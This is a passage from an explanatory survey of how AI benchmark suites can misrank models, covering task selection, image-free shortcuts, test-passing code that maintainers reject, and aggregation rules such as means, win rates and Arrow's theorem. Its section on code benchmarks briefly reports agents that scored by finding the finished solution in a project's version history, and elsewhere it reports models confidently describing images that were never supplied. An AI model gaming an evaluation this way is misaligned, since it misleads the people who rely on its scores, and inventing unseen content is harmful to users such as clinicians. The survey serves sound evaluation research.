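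The chance that a few random tasks rank two models in the wrong order depends mainly on the ratio lead × √k / σ, where k is the number of tasks and σ is the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. In the smaller tuning run, ImageNet labels lead training from scratch by 23.5 points, with a σ of 22.8. Five random tasks give a ratio of 2.3, so by a normal approximation they would pick the wrong model about 1% of the time. For the rotation network and its labels-only rival in the larger run, the ratio is 0.13, so the chance of picking the wrong model is close to 50%.

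Even a set of tasks that ranks the models correctly can badly distort the size of a lead. In the larger run, the five best sets all put the rotation network ahead of the labels-only one, as the full suite does, but by 2.9 to 4.9 points instead of 0.28. The counting task is responsible. The rotation network leads on all but one of the 3,060 five-task sets that include it.

### The same pattern in current suites

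How much careful task selection helps can depend on the field. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tests ways of choosing tasks from descriptions of the data, without looking at any model's scores. One method starts with an unusual dataset and keeps adding the one least like those already chosen. In time series classification, which sorts recordings such as sensor readings into classes, the best method needed only five of 112 datasets to produce a ranking that had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. (Like tau, Spearman's measure compares two rankings on a scale from 1 to −1, but it usually gives a higher number.) In recommender systems, with 30 datasets, choosing carefully was hardly better than choosing at random.

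Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, studied 30 models that answer questions about images, tested on 43 benchmarks in 18 categories. They tried all 8,568 ways of keeping five categories and chose the one that best preserved the models' ranking. Five categories can be enough because the categories overlap heavily. Five underlying patterns account for 97.6% of the variation in the table of scores, measured by sums of squares.

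Choosing tasks at random is riskier. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a suite of 22 tasks in classifying brain recordings made with near-infrared light, reports a median Spearman correlation of 0.92 between the rankings from random sets of five tasks and the full ranking. But the middle 95% of those correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. On the five tasks that the suite shares with an older benchmark, the correlation was 0.78, and only 3 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, so those tasks alone would give little basis for preferring one model to another.

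Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, carried out perhaps the most thorough test of this kind. They compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots and simulated bodies from recorded data, with 57 datasets and extensive tuning for each. They then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their summary measures:

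| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

At 25 datasets the figure was about 10%. It falls partly because 25 datasets are already 44% of the suite they are compared with, so these percentages probably understate how often a new set of tasks would give a different result. Omi and colleagues also found three subsets among the 8,000, with 10 or 12 datasets each, that each put a different algorithm first by a clear margin. An earlier paper introducing one of those algorithms had used 12 datasets. Nothing suggests that its authors chose those datasets to make their algorithm win, but a reader who sees only the 12 results couldn't tell whether they had.

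A leaderboard's top group is usually easier to identify than its winner. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026) tests AI agents on 77 tasks in building 3D games. In 100,000 resamples of the tasks, with the number in each category kept fixed, the agent with the best score came first in only 31.7% of samples but was in the top three in 78.5%. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 public code collections. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and 13 belonged to a leading group that the test could not rank. More problems would help to separate them, but problems from the same 12 collections would reveal little about how the models handle other software.

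Removing a single part of a suite gives similar results. Radhachandran and colleagues left out each ultrasound task with fewer than 500 training examples in turn, and most of the models that changed places were already effectively tied. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge the urgency of a medical case, combines cases from five sources. Leaving out one source, a set of patient questions from Reddit, moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth and brought tau with the full ranking down to 0.76. The best and worst models kept their places. A hospital choosing the top model could ignore this change, but it might matter to one deciding whether a cheaper model was good enough.

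### Telling bias from chance

All of these checks treat the full suite's results as correct, which is reasonable for someone who wants to save money on testing. Gusev and Zaytsev state that they leave aside the wider distribution from which the datasets might come. If the full suite is skewed, however, five tasks that match its results perfectly will also have its bias.

To detect bias, one has to change the mix of tasks deliberately and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Omi and colleagues did this by sorting their 57 datasets by whether the recordings came from human operators, scripted controllers, policies trained through trial and error, policies that copied others, or a combination of planners and trained policies. On average, the rankings from two different sources agreed at a tau of only about 0.17. Random groups of the same sizes agreed at about 0.26,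 so small group size explains most, but not all, of the poor agreement.

The leading algorithm also changed with the data source. An algorithm called ACT came first overall and on human recordings, while others led on scripted, copied and trial-and-error data. Trial-and-error data supplied 32 of the 57 datasets. For a company that trains its robots on human demonstrations, w is therefore well above 1 for data unlike its own. That company would still happen to choose the right algorithm from the full-suite results, because ACT leads both overall and on human recordings, but a company with scripted data would choose the wrong one.

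Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, made a stricter, question-level comparison. They looked for questions on which one family of language models, such as Qwen or Llama, did better than its general ability would predict. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest such differences, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and scored models they had not used to select the questions. As a control, they drew 1,000 random halves under the same restrictions.

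The overall rankings barely changed, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.95 against the full test. The table shows the results for pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other.

| Test | Reversed by the selected half | Reversed by a typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
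| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The last column shows the effect of shortening the test, which is chance error. On four of the five tests, the selected items reversed far more pairs than shortening did, so the excess must come from which items were selected. On WinoGrande there was no excess, and chance alone reversed a third of the close pairs. No family gained consistently across the tests. The results therefore show only that a lead of less than a point often depends on the mix of questions, not which half is closer to the target.

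The mix of subjects can matter just as much. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions from dozens of language-model benchmarks by subject and tested 15 open-weight models. In 29.5% of the pairs of models, the one that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports. Models with similar total scores often had different strengths. Among pairs within five points of each other overall, the typical gap was 1.2 points in total score but 4.7 points within a subject. There was no random control for these figures, so part of them is due to chance. Still, they suggest that two models with nearly equal averages often perform quite differently for a particular use.

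Spreading a test over several benchmarks can help where adding items to one does not. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results for AI agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Leaving out terms for combinations of factors, the error in their ranking of models is

B/b + S/s + I/(b × i)

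where b is the number of benchmarks, s the number of scaffolds and i the number of items per benchmark. B, S and I measure how much the models' relative standing varies from one benchmark, scaffold or item to another. More items shrink only the last term. Within single benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar items would raise the reliability of the ranking by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the number of scaffolds is the main limit. Spreading the same number of items over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75.

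B has much the same role here as the squared covariance had for a single suite. Each benchmark favours some models, and with only one benchmark that advantage looks like ability. Averaging over nine cancels much of it, provided the nine favour different models. If they all leave out the same kind of work, for instance because it is hard to score automatically, the average will leave it out too. Hardy and colleagues similarly note that results which carry over to new tasks of the same sort may still not represent every real use.

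## What test formats and automatic scoring leave out

Even a suite with the right mix of tasks can mislead if individual tasks don't measure what they are meant to. The format may let a model answer without using the ability being tested. For example, a test of visual understanding might show a photograph and ask, "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", which a model can answer without the photograph. A scoring rule can also check only part of what matters. VTAB's conversion of distances into a few classes is a mild example. A more serious one is judging a program only by whether it passes its tests, which can reward code that nobody would want to maintain.

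### Answering without the image

The usual check for unnecessary images is a blind test, in which the tester asks a model the questions without their images and compares its score with that of random guessing. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) did this with more than 20 language models on six popular benchmarks. Google's GeminiPro scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, where random guessing would score 22.1%. Some questions contained their own answers, like the one about the dirt circle. Others needed only general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" On ScienceQA, 57.2% of the questions were answered correctly by at least six of eight strong language models.

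To see how much of a score needs no image, subtract chance from the scores with and without images and divide:

share = (score without images − chance) / (score with images − chance)

The scores below are for GPT-4V, a leading model at the time.

| Benchmark | Chance | Without images | With images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 24.2 | 68.2 | 81.4 | 77% |
| AI2D | 23.8 | 62.5 | 75.3 | 75% |
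| MMMU | 22.1 | 45.1 | 53.6 | 73% |
| MathVista | 17.9 | 25.4 | 44.7 | 28% |
| MMBench | 0.0 | 17.6 | 69.6 | 25% |
| SEED | 24.3 | 28.4 | 71.6 | 9% |

GPT-4V's need for the pictures varied greatly between benchmarks. It could do almost nothing on SEED without them, but on MMMU they added only 8.5 points to its score, so a model could do well there mainly by being a good language model.

Contamination can produce the same result. Another model, Sphinx-X-MoE, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points above the language model it was built on and only 1.2 points below its own score with images. Its later training data probably included some of the questions.

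The same researchers built a new benchmark, MMStar, to avoid both problems. They discarded every question that more than two of eight language models could answer, then chose 1,500 of the rest by hand.

Models have also scored well on other benchmarks without seeing the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images. One of the six was MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, compared with 76% with them.

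These figures overstate the shortcut because they don't subtract chance. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, on which a model with 80% accuracy would keep more than 60% of its score by guessing. On two benchmarks with five options per question, one on microscopy and one on medicine, GPT-5.1 kept 71% and 67% of its accuracy. After subtracting chance, it still kept 57% and 52%.

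The wording of the instructions also affects scores. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A tester who uses such instructions will underestimate what the model can do without images. When the instructions didn't mention the missing image, the leading models confidently described one more than 60% of the time on average, sometimes with a diagnosis. The same could happen in a hospital if a scan failed to upload.

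A large shortcut doesn't necessarily change which model ranks first. Asadi and colleagues compared three models on three benchmarks, and Gemini-3-Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them on all three. They then removed every question that any of the models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro still ranked first on all three. The other two models swapped places on two of the benchmarks, but by only about five and ten questions, which could easily be chance.

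This cleaning method also discards many questions that do require the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The method also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why accuracy on the microscopy benchmark fell from over 60% to between 15% and 23%, roughly what guessing would get. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

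### Patterns in the questions

A blind test measures what a model can already answer without images, but not what it could learn to answer from regularities in the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure this by doing what is normally forbidden. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. The table compares these scores with the same model's scores before training. (For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer.)

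| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench, which covers the layout of rooms shown in video, and CV-Bench both build their questions from templates, and some answers are much more common than others. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. CV-Bench has 64 questions about which object is closer that include books, and the books are closer in 60 of them. An ordinary blind test can miss this. Before training, the model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions as on MMStar, but training raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar.

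On MMMU, by contrast, the model gained almost nothing from training, although GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. GPT-4o must be relying mostly on knowledge from pre-training. Rebalancing the answers would do little for MMMU, though it would fix a counting test in which the answer is usually 2.

A developer can exploit such patterns without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points when it was given the video and by 18.8 points when it was not. Someone who saw only the first result would probably conclude that the model had become much better at judging space.

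Brown and colleagues then filtered out the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to predict. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4. But the filter removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Because it changed the mix of tasks as well as reducing the shortcut, they released the result as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement.

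In an extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists was hardly fair, because they had not studied the more than half a million practice questions used to train the model. Still, the result shows that a model can beat doctors on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray.

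Better questions can make it much harder for models to answer without seeing the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) kept the images of existing benchmarks and generated new questions in four ways, one of which used only the image. Without the images, open models' accuracy on the new questions collapsed. The questions generated from the image alone were also the hardest when models could see it.

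### Whether models use the images they have

A high blind score shows that a model can get that score without the images, but not that it ignores them when it has them. Similarly, a student who can guess many answers on a reading test from the questions alone may still read the passage.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this distinction on text. Models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. On a standard dataset, a model given only the second sentence got 70% right, and one given both got 91%. Srikanth and Rudinger then collected examples that simple models could solve by shortcuts and rewrote the first sentence, the context, so that the right answer changed. A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answer and been wrong. The model given both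 sentences was right at least 75% of the time on seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% of the time on the eighth. A broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the dataset.

The same method works for images, where researchers change the picture and check whether the answer changes. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) pairs normal pictures with altered ones that show an unusual number of some feature, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted correctly in 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average for 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and most of their errors gave the usual number. The models detected some of the changes, since they got about half of the altered pictures right and their internal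 activations carried part of the evidence, but they often answered from learned associations about the object. On an ordinary benchmark, this habit would go unnoticed and even raise scores, because nearly all the rabbits have two ears.

A low blind score can also be misleading. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without the picture, all seven models they tested fell to near chance, so POPE passes the blind test. Yet when the researchers replaced the object with something unrelated, six of the models still answered that it was there in 27% to 63% of cases. Presumably those answers were based on the rest of the scene, just as a baseball game would suggest a glove.

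Inferences like that combine the question with part of the image, so removing the whole image can't expose them. They may be the most common kind of shortcut. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) describes a search for predictive rules in an older image-question dataset. About 90% of the roughly 1.1 million rules found involved both words and objects.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that Molmo2-4B answered 71.3% of questions correctly and LLaVA-NeXT-7B 68.1%. When the images were blanked out, Molmo2-4B took a shortcut on 99.4% of the questions and LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 14.2%.

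### Code that passes its tests

Most coding benchmarks score a program by running tests on it. In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets the code of a real project and a description of a problem, and it writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). As the research group Epoch AI explains, the scorer then runs tests that failed before the official fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge a patch into the official version, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with documentation.

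In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's patches passed the tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge. The table shows how many of those patches had each kind of problem.

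| Problem | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the main function were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. This suggests that passing is weak evidence about the quality of the rest of the work, but only four of the reviewed patches had passed. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain no good ones about one time in sixteen.

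Many of the faults were also easy to fix. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed all 26 tests and worked the same way as the human one, but it was wordy, ignored an existing helper function, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. The average for passing patches was 26 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for a maintainer to do a whole task, so by this rough estimate the agent had saved much of the work.

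### What maintainers accepted

A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified itself. Four active maintainers of three of its projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 problems. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, to see how often the maintainers would reject work that had already been accepted. It did not tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches.

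METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Averaged over the models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and about 23% were acceptable to maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment.

The human baseline of 68% comes from 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's margin of error for the gap does not include. If the true baseline were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. Reviewers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since these were already part of the projects. If that made them more lenient, the true baseline is lower and the gap smaller. Noise among reviewers can explain part of the gap but probably not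 all of it.

To check whether many of the rejected patches needed only small changes, METR also counted patches that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. That narrowed the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, so it is fairly lenient, yet many AI patches that passed the tests did not meet it. Maintainers rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, or failure to solve the problem at all. They had instructions to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

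Standards also differ between projects. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn and 43.1 for the testing tool pytest.

The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the patch. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is also more than a year old.

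The scoring rule may affect the ranking as well as the level. METR estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which each model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Passing the tests | Acceptable to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
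| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results but is level with the oldest model by maintainers' decisions, because its code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models. These estimates are noisy, and METR is confident only in the overall gap between the columns. Even so, someone choosing between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus for work on a shared codebase would want to know about GPT-5's drop in rank.

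### Scoring more of the work

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in these projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. This was rare in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Some agents had found the finished solution in a project's version history, while a scoring bug on another benchmark had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. They recommend reading the record of what the agent did, because a pass or fail alone reveals neither kind of error.

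Another approach is to put the maintainers' standards into the scoring rule. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and listed what a patch must do to be merged. The scorer runs tests, checks that the patch changes only what is necessary, and has a language model judge the style. A patch that fails any essential requirement gets zero. In June 2026, the best model scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

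A fuller scoring rule leaves out less, but it relies more on the maintainers' personal judgment. In one task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was exactly as specified, but the patch failed an essential requirement because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A team that expects to maintain the program for years might well agree that the patch should fail. Someone who needs a small tool to work this afternoon would probably accept it, and for that person the simple tests may be the better proxy.

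## How many task scores become one ranking

A benchmark suite produces a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each task. Someone has to choose an aggregation rule to turn this table into a single ranking. Two sensible rules can rank the same models differently, even when the tasks are well chosen and scored fairly and correctly.

### Averages and win rates

Most suites, including VTAB, use the mean of a model's task scores. The main alternative is the mean win rate, which compares every pair of models on every task and ignores the size of the gap. For m models and k tasks,

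mean win rate of A = (times A beats another model on a task) / ((m − 1) × k)

The larger tuning run on VTAB shows how the two can differ. It compared four networks on 19 tasks, so each network has 57 comparisons with the other three. One network combined ImageNet's labels with Exemplar, an exercise in which a network learns to recognize altered copies of the same image. The wins below are counted from the scores Zhai and colleagues published.

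| Pre-training | Mean accuracy | Wins out of 57 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels plus Exemplar | 72.7 | 39 | 68% |
| Labels plus rotation | 71.5 | 33 | 58% |
| Labels only | 71.2 | 36 | 63% |
| None | 59.2 | 6 | 11% |

The rotation network ranks second by mean score and third by win rate. Its 17.4-point lead over the labels-only network at counting objects contributes 0.9 points to the comparison of their means, more than the gap between those means. Win rate counts that lead as only one win, and the labels-only network beats the rotation network on 10 of the 19 tasks.

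The win rate has the opposite weakness, because a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. Two of those ten wins are by 0.1 and 0.2 points. If the rotation network had lost both, it would have come second by win rate as well.

### Weights that nobody chose

A plain mean gives every task the same weight, but some abilities still count for more than others, partly because several tasks can come from the same source. In VTAB, the CLEVR collection of computer-drawn scenes supplies both the counting task and a distance task, so its images account for 2/19 of the score, twice the share of a collection that supplies one task. Tasks that share images are not necessarily duplicates, though. The rotation network is far ahead at counting CLEVR objects but trails by 0.2 points at judging their distance.

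Duplication is clearer when two tests rank models in nearly the same order. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, used scores for 51 models to look for such pairs among 12 benchmarks for physical AI, models that help robots perceive and act in the world. Two of the benchmarks test pointing, where the model gives the image coordinates of an object or a free space, and their rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Two others, on spatial relations and on depth and counting, have a correlation of 0.88.

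In an equally weighted average, pointing gets 2/12 of the weight and reasoning about video gets 1/12. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each of the two pairs of columns into one, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places, while GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine.

Merging almost any columns would change some models' ranks, and Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present their merged ranking as the correct one. Pointing might deserve more than a sixth of the weight for a company whose robot arm has to pick things up. But its weight in the average depended on how many pointing tests happened to be in common use.

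Differences in the spread of scores create a second hidden weight. If all models score about the same on a task, that task hardly affects their order in a mean. The two pointing benchmarks have standard deviations of 18.1 and 19.8 points, while the other similar pair has 8.0 and 6.1. A model one standard deviation above average on both pointing benchmarks gains 3.2 points in a plain mean over the 12 benchmarks. The same relative standing on the other pair adds only 1.2 points.

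VTAB has the same problem. Across the 18 networks in its main study, accuracy ranges from 7.4% to 89.1% on cat and dog breeds, but only from 65.9% to 82.1% on tumour tissue. Going from the worst score to the best adds 4.3 points to a network's mean on the breed task and 0.9 on the tissue task. Which task influences the ranking most also depends on which models are compared. In the larger run, the three networks that used all of ImageNet's labels are within two points of each other on breeds, so the counting task affects their ranking far more.

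Zhai and colleagues recognized these hidden weights and checked whether they changed the results. They compared the ranking by plain mean with the rankings from several other rules:

| Alternative rule | Tau, 1,000 examples | Tau, full data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each task group | 0.969 | 0.991 |
| Equal weight for each image collection | 0.959 | 0.978 |
| Geometric mean | 0.951 | 0.973 |
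| Repeated elimination of the weakest model | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Average rank | 0.873 | 0.925 |

The lowest value, 0.873, is for average rank, which gives the same order as the mean win rate when there are no ties. At that value, about 10 of the 153 pairs of networks changed order. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the mean was robust enough, and they liked that anyone can compute a model's mean without knowing the other models' scores. Their conclusion is reasonable for 18 networks that differ so widely in performance, but the rotation and labels-only networks are so close that their order depends on which rule is used.

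### Tasks as voters

The mean win rate uses only the order of the models on each task, much as an election uses voters' rankings of candidates. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) develop this comparison, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They call a suite cardinal if it averages scores and ordinal if it combines rankings. Ordinal suites avoid the problem of spread, but a famous theorem about voting applies to them.

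The economist Kenneth Arrow published the theorem in 1950. He proved that with three or more models, no rule for combining task rankings can meet all of four conditions that one might reasonably set. The rule should turn every possible combination of task rankings into one overall ranking (universality). If every task ranks model A above model B, the overall ranking should too (unanimity). No single task should always decide the result (no dictator). The overall order of A and B should depend only on how the tasks order those two models (independence).

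The proof shrinks the set of tasks that determines the result. A group of tasks is decisive if, whenever they all rank one model above another, the overall ranking does too. By unanimity, all the tasks together are decisive. We can split a decisive group into two parts, X and Y. Suppose the tasks in X rank three models A, B, C, those in Y rank them C, A, B, and all other tasks rank them B, C, A. X and Y both put A above B, so the overall ranking must too. If it also puts A above C, it matches X and differs from every other task. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, an order found only in Y.

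Either way, the overall ranking of one pair of models follows a smaller group of tasks, even though all the other tasks rank that pair the opposite way. By independence, this holds however the tasks rank the remaining models, and a further step extends it from that pair to every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single task that decides the ranking of every pair, called a dictator.

The mean win rate fails on independence. Zhang and Hardt demonstrate this with nine tasks and three models, to which they add a fourth, D:

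| Tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5–7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8–9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A beats B on six tasks and C on four, which makes 10 wins. B beats A on three and C on seven, also 10. C has 7 wins, so A and B tie for first. When D enters, B beats it on all nine tasks but A beats it on only six. B now has 19 wins and A has 16, so B ranks first alone, although no task has changed its order of A, B and C. (Zhang and Hardt divide by 36 and print 17/36 for A. A recount gives 16/36, and B leads in either case.)

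D ranks directly below B on every task, as a slightly weaker version of B might. A developer could therefore improve a model's position by entering a second, worse model.

The same thing can happen with real scores. In VTAB's main study, one network learned only from rotation puzzles, and another from a tenth of ImageNet's labels plus the Exemplar exercise. The second network beats the first on 10 of the 19 tasks. But when all 18 networks are compared, the rotation-only network has the higher mean win rate, 72% to 68%, because it does better against the other 16.

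The mean isn't an ordinal rule, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it. Adding a model can't change the order of the existing ones, because it doesn't affect their scores. But the mean gives equal weight to a point on every task, even if points are much easier to gain on some tasks than on others.

### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem says that an ordinal rule can go wrong, but not how often or how badly. To measure that, Zhang and Hardt define two quantities for a suite. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. Add up each model's ranks over the k tasks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

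diversity = 1 − 12S / (k²(m³ − m))

Diversity is 0 when every task gives the same ranking, because the rank totals are then as far apart as possible. It is close to 1 when the rankings are random, because the totals are then nearly equal. In the nine-task example without D, the rank totals are 17, 17 and 20, so S is 6 and diversity is 0.96.

Sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that supposedly irrelevant changes can cause. For ordinal suites, Zhang and Hardt rank the top fifth of the models and then look for the set of weaker models whose addition most disturbs that ranking. For cardinal suites, they replace some labels with random ones, choosing the proportion for each task so as to disturb the ranking most. They measure the change as the share of model pairs that switch order, which is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. They call this Kendall's tau, but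 it is a distance, and a value of 0.12 corresponds to a usual tau of 0.76. They also report the largest change in any one model's rank, as a share of the largest change possible.

They studied seven cardinal suites, and the printed results include these:

| Suite | Diversity | Pairs that change order | Biggest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

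More diverse suites were more sensitive. Across the cardinal suites, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by the pairs of models that changed order, and 0.77 when it was measured by the biggest move in rank. Across eleven ordinal suites, the correlations were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50, possibly because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores. In more than half of the ordinal suites, adding weaker models could move one of the top models at least half the length of the ranking.

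The fitted lines also include artificial suites, such as one with identical tasks and one with random scores. If the correlations include them too, they probably make the relationship look stronger than it is among real suites. Some relationship is bound to exist, because changing the task weights cannot alter a mean ranking when all tasks give the same ranking.

Zhang and Hardt describe VTAB as one of the less diverse suites, and they plot its results for 16 models without printing the values. The scores of the 18 networks in the main study give a diversity of about 0.37. For the three fully labelled networks in the larger tuning run, it is about 0.98, so their order varies between tasks almost as if it were random. Diversity therefore depends on the models as well as the tasks, and a suite that gives a stable ranking of a wide range of models can still give an unstable one for the few that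 a buyer is considering.

### Is label noise really irrelevant?

The cardinal results depend on treating random labels as an irrelevant change. As in Salaudeen and Hardt's thought experiment, adding random labels to a task preserves the expected order of the models but shrinks the gaps between their scores. The task then has less influence on the mean, so adding different amounts of noise to different tasks has the same effect as weighting them differently.

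If about a third of the labels in VTAB's counting task were random, the rotation network's lead on that task would shrink from 17.4 points to under 12, and the labels-only network would have the higher mean score. Neither network would have changed, and the rotation network would still be clearly better at counting.

This is a fair criticism of the mean, because benchmark makers rarely know how noisy their labels are, and an unknown error rate shouldn't decide which task matters most. But Zhang and Hardt's test allowed far more extreme noise. All but about 1% of a task's labels could be random, which comes close to deleting the task, as they point out for the case where every label is random. On VTAB's road task, 1% of the test set is seven images, so the order of the models on that task would be mostly luck.

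They also searched for the most damaging combination of noise levels, which accidental errors would be unlikely to match. When at least half of each task's labels were kept intact, the worst case for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% of pairs to 13%, but one model could still move by 45% of the possible distance.

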